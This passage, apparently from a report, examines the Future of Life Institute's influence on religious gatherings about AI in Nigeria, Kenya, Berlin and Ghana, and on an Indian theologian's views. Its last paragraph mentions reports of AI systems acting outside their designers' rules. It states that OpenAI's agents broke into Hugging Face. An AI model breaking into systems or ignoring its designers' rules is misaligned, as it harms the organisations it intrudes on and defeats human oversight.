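One way to judge FLI's influence is to look at meetings where it had no reported role. A Muslim foundation's conference in Ilorin, Nigeria, in November 2024 urged religious leaders to learn digital ethics, according to the Nigerian Tribune. African evangelicals who met in Nairobi in May 2025 heard that AI had immense potential for church ministry, according to Acts Social's *AI can deepen, fast-track ministry engagement* (2025). Church organisations that met in Berlin chose digital rights and accountability as their theme. SECAM's *Workshop in Ghana to promote ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a workshop on AI and ethics that Ghana's Catholic bishops held in May 2026.

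Superintelligence was not the advertised subject of any of these meetings, although an attendee may have raised it. Religious leaders clearly took an interest in AI without FLI's help, but artificial general intelligence seems to be on the agenda mainly when FLI helps to set it. The source of the worry about foreign technology is harder to identify. The worry fits Nigerian history and appears in the bishops' own words, but Jones also led sessions in Nairobi on what the race to build AI could do to African culture.

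FLI's involvement does not guarantee that its main demand is adopted. Jones was one of three lead writers of Richardson's draft, which describes FLI's call to ban uncontrollable superintelligence but leaves that ban out of its recommendations to governments. The recommendations include a ban on autonomous weapons, a refusal to treat AI systems as legal persons, and free or cheap AI for poorer countries. The last of these suggests that slowing AI down was not the main aim.

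The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel came closer to the AI risk argument, without any reported prompting from FLI. At an Evangelical Fellowship of India webinar in October 2026, he linked reports of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules to the biblical story of human disobedience, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. The comparison explains loss of control through a story churchgoers know, in which creatures ignore their maker's instructions. Samuel no longer needed a campaigner to tell him that this could happen with AI, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier.
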